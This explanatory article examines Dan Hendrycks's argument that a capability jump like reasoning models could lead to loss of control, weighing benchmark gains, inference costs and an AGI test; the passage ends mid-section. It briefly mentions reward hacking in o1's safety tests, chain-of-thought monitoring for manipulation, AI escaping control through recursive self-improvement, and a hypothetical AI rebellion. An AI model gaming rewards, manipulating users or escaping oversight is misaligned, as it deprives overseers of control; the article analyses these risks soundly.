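# Could a jump like inference-time reasoning lead to existential risk? Dan Hendrycks's account and the arguments against it

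## What inference-time reasoning is and what the question asks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely known one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests rose quickly afterwards, and reasoning is now a standard part of the leading models. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that another advance of similar size could bring AI to human level. He argues that such AI could take over the work of AI research, and that people might then permanently lose control of the outcome.

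### Answering without reasoning

A language model is a neural network, which is made of many simple connected units. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of building the model, the developer feeds it a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") until the network predicts well how a text continues. To answer a question, the network produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next. Each run uses roughly the same amount of computation, whether the question is about the capital of France or the product of two long numbers. A model that goes straight to its answer therefore has little computation with which to work anything out.

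The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, illustrates the effect with two models' responses to a riddle, lightly adapted from real responses. The riddle describes a thing that looks dark in the morning light, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning immediately answered that the thing was a sugar cube, then defended this answer line by line, but poorly. Sugar cubes are usually white, so the model explained that one looks dark after somebody drops it into coffee. It had chosen an answer before working through the riddle, and everything it wrote afterwards was in support of that answer.

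The reasoning model started from the clues. It restated each line in general terms, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and compared them with the lines about grinding and drowning. It settled on the coffee bean, partly because coffee suits the morning. At one point the model wrote that the pencil and the candle fit well, but the reason it gave counts against them. This mistake didn't change the answer, since the model had already listed the right candidate. Whatever a model has written becomes part of the input for its next token, so the chain of steps serves as scratch paper, and a longer chain means more computation on the same problem.

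### How developers make a reasoning model

Asking a model to work in steps predates o1. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the idea to a May 2022 paper that introduced the trick of telling a model to "think step by step". OpenAI's advance was to train a model to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

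The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a collection of problems with known answers, such as the product of 17 and 24. The model attempts each problem many times. In one attempt it multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340, multiplies 17 by 4 to get 68, and adds the two to get 408. In another it adds wrongly and gets 398. A program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 408, so nobody has to write out example solutions or check the working. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make steps like those in the successful attempt more likely and steps like those in the failed one less likely. Over a great many problems, the model becomes more likely to use methods that tend to produce right answers.

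Bengio and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that people prefer. Those preferences take longer to collect, and a model can more easily earn rewards through flattery. Mathematics and code suit the newer method because a program can check a result or run the code against tests. Its weakness is that bad reasoning can earn the same reward as sound reasoning if it reaches the right answer, which is 408 in the example. When a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. OpenAI noted instances of it in the safety tests of o1.

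OpenAI gave few details of its own algorithm, but *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the results. In training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop approaches that were not working. On a mathematics examination for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. The announcement also plots o1's accuracy on this examination against training compute, the computation used to build a model, and inference compute, the computation used each time the model runs. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts, but compute is on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains require multiplying the compute repeatedly.

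For most of the preceding decade developers had made models better mainly by enlarging the training run. Inference-time reasoning, which means spending more computation while the model is answering, gave them another way. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a rough exchange rate between the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

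An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a model that uses a hundred times as much computation on an answer gains 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude, about the same as from a 25-fold increase in pre-training. Ord warns against relying on the formula because the benefit varies so much with the task. It is greatest where someone can check the solution objectively, where the work has many steps, and where people need a long time. He says extra inference helps with problems that call for what psychologists call System 2, which is slow and methodical thought, as opposed to System 1, which is quick intuition. A user can also match the computation to the problem, using a thousand times the usual amount for a deep piece of mathematics and the usual amount for a simple request, whereas a larger pre-trained model uses more computation on every request.

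### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and was known for his technical work before his warnings about AI. The World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* profile credits him with the GELU function, a small mathematical component of nearly all modern language models, and with several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. OpenAI reported o1's gains on tests that included two of these benchmarks, MMLU (a broad exam of academic subjects) and MATH (competition problems), though leading models already did so well on MATH that OpenAI no longer considered it useful for telling them apart.

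After his doctorate, Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on what it calls societal-scale risks. According to its *Research Projects* page, the center avoids research that makes systems safer only by making them more capable in general. In May 2023 it published a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported in a profile of Hendrycks that year that more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders had signed it. He told the magazine that he considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor and worried more about a race between militaries than one between companies.

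Hendrycks has also advised AI companies. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar a year, and in November 2024 he took a similar role at Scale AI for twelve dollars (Fortune, 2024). Both posts appear to be over, though some biographies still list them. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when Hendrycks spoke at a New York Times conference in November 2026, the moderator said he had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. There he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems. The same week his center organised a public statement that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, is "not a safe AI company". He is therefore a campaigner as well as a researcher, and he pairs his account of the danger with a policy proposal.

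### AGI, superintelligence and the two kinds of catastrophe

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which people define in different ways. At the November conference Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that today's models already qualify. Hendrycks uses a more demanding definition, under which an AGI must match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system that outdoes professors at algebra but cannot retain what it learned last week would fall short, because the definition requires versatility as well as proficiency. A 2025 paper with Hendrycks as lead author turns this definition into a ten-part test. The definition covers only thinking, so an AGI need not have a body or be able to do housework.

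Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The gap between a well-educated adult and a superintelligence is large, so an argument that AGI is near does not by itself show that superintelligence is near.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of disaster on the scale of a whole society or the world, such as one that kills millions of people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A catastrophe from which people recover is not existential, however terrible.

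Suppose somebody uses an AI system to make a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills several million people. Hendrycks takes this possibility seriously enough to measure it. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he described a project in which doctoral students in virology photographed their laboratory benches, uploaded the pictures and asked an AI what to do next. If models can give such help, he said, the ability to create and manipulate viruses could spread from a few hundred specialists to anybody able to get round a model's safeguards. The pandemic would be catastrophic but not existential, because billions of people would survive, with governments, laboratories and farms, and could rebuild. A disease would be existential only if it killed everyone or left too few survivors for any recovery.

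Suppose that AI systems run the economy, the power supply and the armed forces, and that people have permanently lost the ability to correct them or shut them down. This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because no later generation could reverse it. If engineers regained control after a month, it would be only a grave accident. The difference is permanence, which is also the hardest part to establish, since people living through the first month could not tell whether anyone would regain control.

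Hendrycks raised a vaguer version of this case in the interview when he asked whether people would be disempowered if they automated the whole economy and willingly left every important decision to AI. On the definition above, that depends on whether they could still take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues set a slightly lower threshold for loss of control. They apply the term when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A path may exist even if it is unclear, so loss of control in their sense could be temporary and would not by itself be existential.

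### Two questions and five premises

People discussing reasoning models and extinction often treat two questions as one. The first is whether reasoning models are themselves an existential danger. The second is whether jumps like the one that produced them could bring AI to a dangerous level.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They used evidence from before December 2025, and models have advanced a good deal since. Still, writing out steps does not in itself make a system harder to control, and it may even help. When OpenAI released o1, it argued that overseers could watch the chain of thought for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. The argument assumes that the chain is legible and faithfully records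 how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI hid the raw chain from users, partly for competitive reasons, and showed them a summary.

Hendrycks's argument does not need reasoning models to be dangerous. It treats them as a specimen of how AI advances, so the observation that o1 caused no disaster leaves it untouched. It has five premises:

1. Jumps happen. A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is much faster than the preceding trend and comes from one identifiable advance. Hendrycks points out that AI systems could once barely do arithmetic, and that by 2024 they had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
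2. Few jumps remain before AGI. The relevant unit is the standard breakthrough, an advance on the scale of the first reasoning models: more than routine engineering, less than a change of paradigm. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article to which Hendrycks contributed substantially, expect most of the remaining distance to take only business-as-usual research and engineering.
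3. AGI can automate AI research. Hendrycks calls the fully autonomous form an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. The commoner name is recursive self-improvement, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, explains as AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems.
4. That loop may escape control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, give the usual reason: once AI can train a more powerful successor on its own, progress would speed up dramatically, and humans might no longer be able to direct it.
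5. The loss may be permanent. Without this premise the argument arrives at a catastrophe, possibly a very large one, from which people could recover.

The argument depends on all five premises, which can be unlikely to all be true even if each is fairly likely. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together about a 33% chance. Because the last two premises use the word "may", the argument shows only that a jump could lead to existential catastrophe, not how probable that is, even if every premise is true. Someone who rejects a premise rules out only this route to catastrophe, and not others such as the engineered pandemic, which requires neither AGI nor automated research.

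## How large the jump was and where it stopped

Hendrycks's first premise is that scores rose much faster with reasoning models than before, and that one identifiable advance caused the rise. The rise is easier to check than its cause because several developers released an ordinary model and then, within weeks or months, a reasoning model built on the same or a similar base model.

### Scores before and after

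Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) a score of 150. The best score among ordinary models was rising by about 6 points a year.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain | Time between releases |
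|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview, 135.8 | 6.7 | five weeks |
| DeepSeek | V3, 133.1 | R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | under four weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 | four months |

Each gain is worth roughly a year of progress at the old rate. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the similar gains at three companies are stronger evidence than any one row. The row for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may well understate the effect because, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes, V3 had already been trained partly on output from an earlier version of R1. The full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scored another seven points above the preview.

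The gains varied widely between tests. The rise from 12% to 74% that OpenAI reported on a high-school mathematics examination was unusually large. Epoch AI compared the ordinary and reasoning models in its collection and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others.

In the same analysis, the researchers estimated how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, using a curve relating compute to score across a family of ordinary models. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, it would have needed about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. Other tests and models gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Building o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than building GPT-4o. Epoch thinks reasoning was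 plausibly a larger advance on these tests than the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But the estimate is based on little data and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on.

When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a newer test of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The rise reflects everything developers did in the 22 months between, including giving models tools. It doesn't compare models with and without reasoning, because OpenAI had released o1 before the exam was published.

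### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

A reasoning model could beat its predecessor by making better use of the same number of tokens or by making good use of many more. The difference affects cost because a developer pays for training once but for tokens every time someone asks a question. Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025. Hendrycks and others had told him that the new training makes a model much better with the same number of tokens.

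Ord needed a reasoning model and the ordinary model beneath it. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its base. He then proceeded as follows:

1. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, at several settings. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the points lay close to a straight line.
2. He followed that line back to the number of tokens the base model wrote.
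3. He measured how far the base model's score fell below the line at that point. This gap is the gain from better reasoning at a fixed length.
4. He credited the rest of the climb, along the line to the reasoning model's best score, to longer reasoning.

| Test | Better reasoning at the same length | Longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
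| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the competition problems, the longest reasoning chains were about 30 times the length of the base model's answers, and so cost about 30 times as much at each use. The extra training added only about 1% to the cost of the base model. By Ord's rough exchange rate, described earlier, a 30-fold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 × log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.03 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, or about elevenfold. That is close to Epoch's central estimate for the whole benefit of reasoning.

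Epoch AI had split the credit about evenly between training and extended thinking. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off and attributed the remaining gain to training. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of that gain came from longer output. Epoch also measured the gain in equivalent training compute, while Ord used percentage points.

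Ord's split rests on one pair of models and three tests with definite answers. The straight line also can't be quite right near 0% or 100%, although he reports that length still accounts for most of the gain with S-shaped curves. A more basic problem is that training and length depend on each other. An ordinary model left to write 30 times as much would not have gained 45 points on the practice exam, because it had not learned to use the extra length. Training was therefore more than a minor factor, even though the percentages attribute most of the gain to length, which users must keep paying for.

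Developers could also use more compute for the reinforcement learning itself. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's case that this gives poor returns, and then disputes it. Ord starts from the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, in which a hundredfold increase in inference compute took o1 from about 20% to about 80% on the mathematics exam, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute took it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

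Such increases were practical at first because reinforcement learning started with so little compute. If it accounts for 1% of the training compute, ten times as much is still only about 10%. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning already matched pre-training compute in its Grok 4 model by July 2025. Ord concluded that year that the gains reinforcement learning could bring with little extra total compute were nearly over.

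Epoch replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the slopes come from a handful of points, and better algorithms can change the slopes. In one comparison of training methods, at a much smaller scale, the better method had more than twice the slope of the other. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs. Scores on Epoch's index kept rising at the same pace into 2026, which counts against a general slowdown, but other improvements could have made up for weaker returns from reinforcement learning.

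### Why a straight line can mean fast-rising costs

On the logarithmic axis of OpenAI's o1 charts, a straight line means that each further point multiplies the cost instead of adding a fixed amount to it. With the figures for inference, the straight stretch is roughly

score = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(cost),

where the cost of the 20% score is 1. A score of 50% then costs 10 and a score of 80% costs 100. A score of 70% costs about 46, so the last ten points cost more than everything before them.

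In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay, Ord applied this to o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI had announced o3 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and had been hard for language models. The o1 models had reached at most 32%, and months later o3 reached 88%. o3's best result used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest setting, and it cost about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned that version of o3 for the benchmark. With no results for the two models at the same cost, outsiders could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from spending more on inference.

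Other researchers had run ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Their results looked much the same as o1's on a logarithmic axis. Ord guessed that o1 did better than such brute force, but OpenAI's charts gave little evidence of it. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, would be more convincing evidence.

Cost also affects how dangerous a new capability is when it first appears. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasted a human-level system that costs ten cents an hour with one that costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would rush to use the first, while the second might have little effect for some time. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that if a superhuman AI were expensive enough, there would at first be too little computing power to run the many copies a rebellion would need.

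### How long the extra cost lasts

In his essay on o3, Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year through better algorithms and cheaper chips combined. At that rate, o3's thousandfold excess cost would take about five years to disappear.

Later measurements are faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter. Four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original price, which is roughly a 13-fold fall each year. A 30-fold surcharge then lasts

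ln 30 / ln 13 = 3.40 / 2.56 ≈ 1.33 years,

or about 16 months. A thousandfold excess would last 2.7 years.

After those 16 months, a long chain of reasoning costs what a short answer cost at the start. Short answers will have become cheaper too, so a chain 30 times as long still costs about 30 times as much as a short answer from the same model. The calculation also holds the score fixed, so a user who spends the savings on longer chains to get a higher score may not pay any less. And it assumes that prices follow the cost of running the models, which may not be true while companies sell at a loss.

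Assuming a steady rate is another simplification. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In their most striking example, from the early period, OpenAI released a model on 31 January 2025 that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. (Roodman and Bye call it o3, but Epoch's index lists o3-mini on that date and o3 in April.) In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months.

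Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found price falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It cites another that found falls of 24.5-fold on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 and 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. The surcharge is temporary at every rate below, but it could last one year or three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time to cancel a 30-fold surcharge |
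|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024, in *The Price of Progress* | 35 months |
| 4-fold | Ord's estimate of January 2025, in Forethought | 29 months |
| 4.7-fold | Scores first reached two years earlier, in Roodman and Bye | 26 months |
| 13-fold | Average, in Roodman and Bye | 16 months |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500, in *The Price of Progress* | 13 months |

The savings come from training small models to imitate large ones, training models to reason more concisely, and improving chips. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens that December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch also warns that small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks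 than on other tasks, which would make the measured drop in cost larger than the real one.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices and found that, after adjusting for model quality, the price per token roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, however, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price of each token fell. This is compatible with the 13-fold figure, because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that reaches an old score, whereas a buyer who moves to newer models that write more may pay as much per task as before. Zhu's results also show that such estimates are fragile. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of 0.73.

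Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to Ord that higher spending on a task may also just mean that the task is bigger. If a new model spends ten times as much as its predecessor, but on a job that would cost ten times as much in human wages, it is no less competitive with a person. Redwood would therefore count a gain as inference scaling only if it came from spending more relative to the human cost.

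The cost of reasoning therefore mainly delays the risk that Hendrycks describes. A capability that is extremely expensive when it first appears is likely to become affordable within a few years, and Ord thinks researchers and governments could use that time.

### Subjects where answers can be checked

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, objected that the gains from inference were smaller than earlier ones and limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the answers are clear and known in advance. Training with verifiable rewards makes such a limit plausible, because no program can confirm that a short story is moving or that a business plan is wise.

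Some early evidence fits. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement over GPT-4o when people used o1-preview for personal writing and editing. Epoch AI found barely any gain on a benchmark of creative fiction. Scores did improve on most of the benchmarks it examined, but benchmarks tend to consist of questions with definite answers, so they are a poor sample of the work people do.

Later results count against the claim that the gains were small. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI's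 models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published that proof, including a version in Lean, with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers first marked several of those answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

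These results show how large the gains are in subjects where answers can be checked, but provide much less evidence of how widely the gains spread. A proof in Lean is about as checkable as an answer can be, and Chandra and colleagues chose well-defined problems with a final answer to compare. The mathematics results therefore barely weaken Brookings's objection about breadth. The gains also can't all be attributed to reasoning, since models had improved in many other ways by 2026.

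Questions that people find easy are a better test of breadth. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text.

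That finding suggests that whether an answer can be checked does not quite determine whether reasoning helps. It is usually easy to check what a picture shows or where a photograph was taken, yet Epoch AI found little benefit from reasoning on GeoBench, a test in which models guess a photograph's location. More steps help when the model has the information it needs and has to work something out from it. If it has misread the picture, it will reason at length from the wrong facts. Conversely, several reasoning models beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended creative answers, which have no stored solution to check against. Developers are also working on training methods for answers that are hard to verify, as OpenAI did for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

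Everyday professional work remains a weak point. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, according to its *Our latest work*. None met the standard it expects of an employee, even though the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. Fable 5.2 also failed more than half of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brookings was right that the gains are concentrated. They extend beyond its four subjects, but the best results in mathematics are still far ahead of how well models do ordinary jobs.

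### A step and a steeper line

A new method could lift scores once and leave the later rate of progress unchanged, or it could raise the rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for both. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early scores on each of four measures and compared how well each curve predicted the later scores. The measures included the capabilities index and the "time horizon" reported by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time.

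On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models existed, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

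Epoch AI's two trend lines for the capabilities index, updated in September 2026, allow a rough comparison of the initial jump with the faster progress that followed. When o1-preview appeared, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. From then on the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the other line, if extended, would have been at about 144. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that 18-point gap, and the faster progress afterwards accounts for the rest. The extended line is hypothetical because developers stopped building leading models without reasoning.

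The steeper trend shows no sign yet of levelling off. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, compared with the roughly 168 that the earlier trend projected for the best model. Epoch changed the index's statistical method that month, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. Reasoning arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and a large increase in inference compute, and Epoch could not separate their effects. Epoch also counts every new model from early 2025 onward as a reasoning model, so the steeper trend includes any other improvements developers made. The acceleration may also have begun before reasoning contributed to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before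 o1-preview, and the one in METR's measure to October. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the change in METR's measure to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. These fitted dates could easily be wrong by some months because so few leading models are released each year.

There was both a jump and a faster trend. The jump was worth between nine months and a year of earlier progress, and it is well supported because three companies saw similar gains within months of one another when they moved to reasoning models. The faster trend has mattered more since then, but the case for crediting it to reasoning alone is weak. Hendrycks's first premise holds for the jump, which fits his picture of a single identifiable advance. If another breakthrough followed the same pattern,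 most of its effect would come over the following two years, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of developers' other work.

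## How many such jumps remain before AGI

Hendrycks's second premise is that AI needs only a few more advances on the scale of the first reasoning models to reach AGI, and perhaps just one. Checking this premise requires a list of what models still cannot do and a judgement about how hard each gap is to close. Hendrycks and his collaborators published such a list in October 2025, and an article he contributed to that month gave the judgements.

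### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three sizes. Business-as-usual research and engineering is incremental work, such as collecting better audio for training or making a model respond faster. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the one behind o1-preview. A paradigm shift changes the whole field, as the pre-trained Transformer did. They conclude that AGI requires one more standard breakthrough, plus business-as-usual research and engineering.

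The article is close to Hendrycks's view, but it is not his statement. Khoja, a co-author of the paper that defines AGI, presents the opinions as his own, and Hiscott helped develop and write the article.

The three sizes aren't defined numerically, and they don't match measured gains well. Epoch AI thought that reasoning had plausibly improved test results more than the Transformer had, which would make reasoning, a standard breakthrough, larger than the Transformer, a paradigm shift. The labels better describe how much developers had to change. A reasoning model is still a pre-trained Transformer, with another stage of training on top. On that reading, Khoja and Hiscott claim that developers can reach AGI by adding one new thing to their existing models, without starting again on a different design.

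### A ten-part test of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison with a well-educated adult into a test scored from 0% to 100%. They based its structure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built that theory from more than a century of ability tests, using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well.

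The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and divides each into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes four points for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. The researchers test induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which each figure follows from a pattern. A model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. The researchers score the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points.

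The table gives the scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with Khoja and Hiscott's view of what each gap needs.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What GPT-5 mainly lacked | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Some cultural knowledge | Not discussed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nothing | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nothing | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules in pictures | Business as usual |
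| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Keeping track of sounds and images | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented facts | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, intuitive physics | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, fine differences in speech sounds | Business as usual |
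| Speed | 3 | 3 | Fast responses to images and sounds | Business as usual |
| Total | 27% | 57% | | |

A score of 100% is harder to reach than the informal definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve it for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the test covers, so a typical graduate would presumably score lower.

GPT-5 lacked 43 points on this test, and memory storage accounts for only ten of them. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary work to supply nearly all the other 33, so most of the remaining gap depends on whether they are right about ordinary work.

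### The gaps that may need only ordinary work

Their case is strongest where scores were already rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%, and the AGI test requires more than 80%. If scores kept rising at the same pace, 1.8 points a month, a model would pass 80% about five months after GPT-5.

In other areas, one developer was already well ahead, which suggests that the others could catch up using known methods. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while the AGI test allows less than 5%. Anthropic's models made up far fewer. In speech, a start-up called Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies, probably because those companies had other priorities.

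Progress on vision is more doubtful. IntPhys 2 tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance, and the AGI test requires more than 85%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that this kind of understanding may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve results everywhere, so a large gain from ordinary engineering would not surprise them. They may be right, but they have no rising trend to support this forecast, as they do for spatial reasoning.

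Weak vision also lowers models' scores elsewhere in the test. The leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text. An engineer found that enlarging the puzzles in ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles on which OpenAI had tested o3, made models do much worse. GPT-5 lost six points on visual processing, three on visual working memory and, it seems, two on visual induction. The total of 11 is slightly more than it lost on memory storage. If vision also needs a standard breakthrough, the number of breakthroughs remaining rises from one to two.

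Results from 2026 support the forecast for reasoning better than the one for vision. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but still had trouble with the third version. Vision still accounted for most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of questions that people find easy.

### Continual learning

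Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training and retain what was learned. Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, so someone who explains an office's filing rules to the model on Monday must explain them again in a new session on Tuesday, unless the software feeds Monday's conversation back in.

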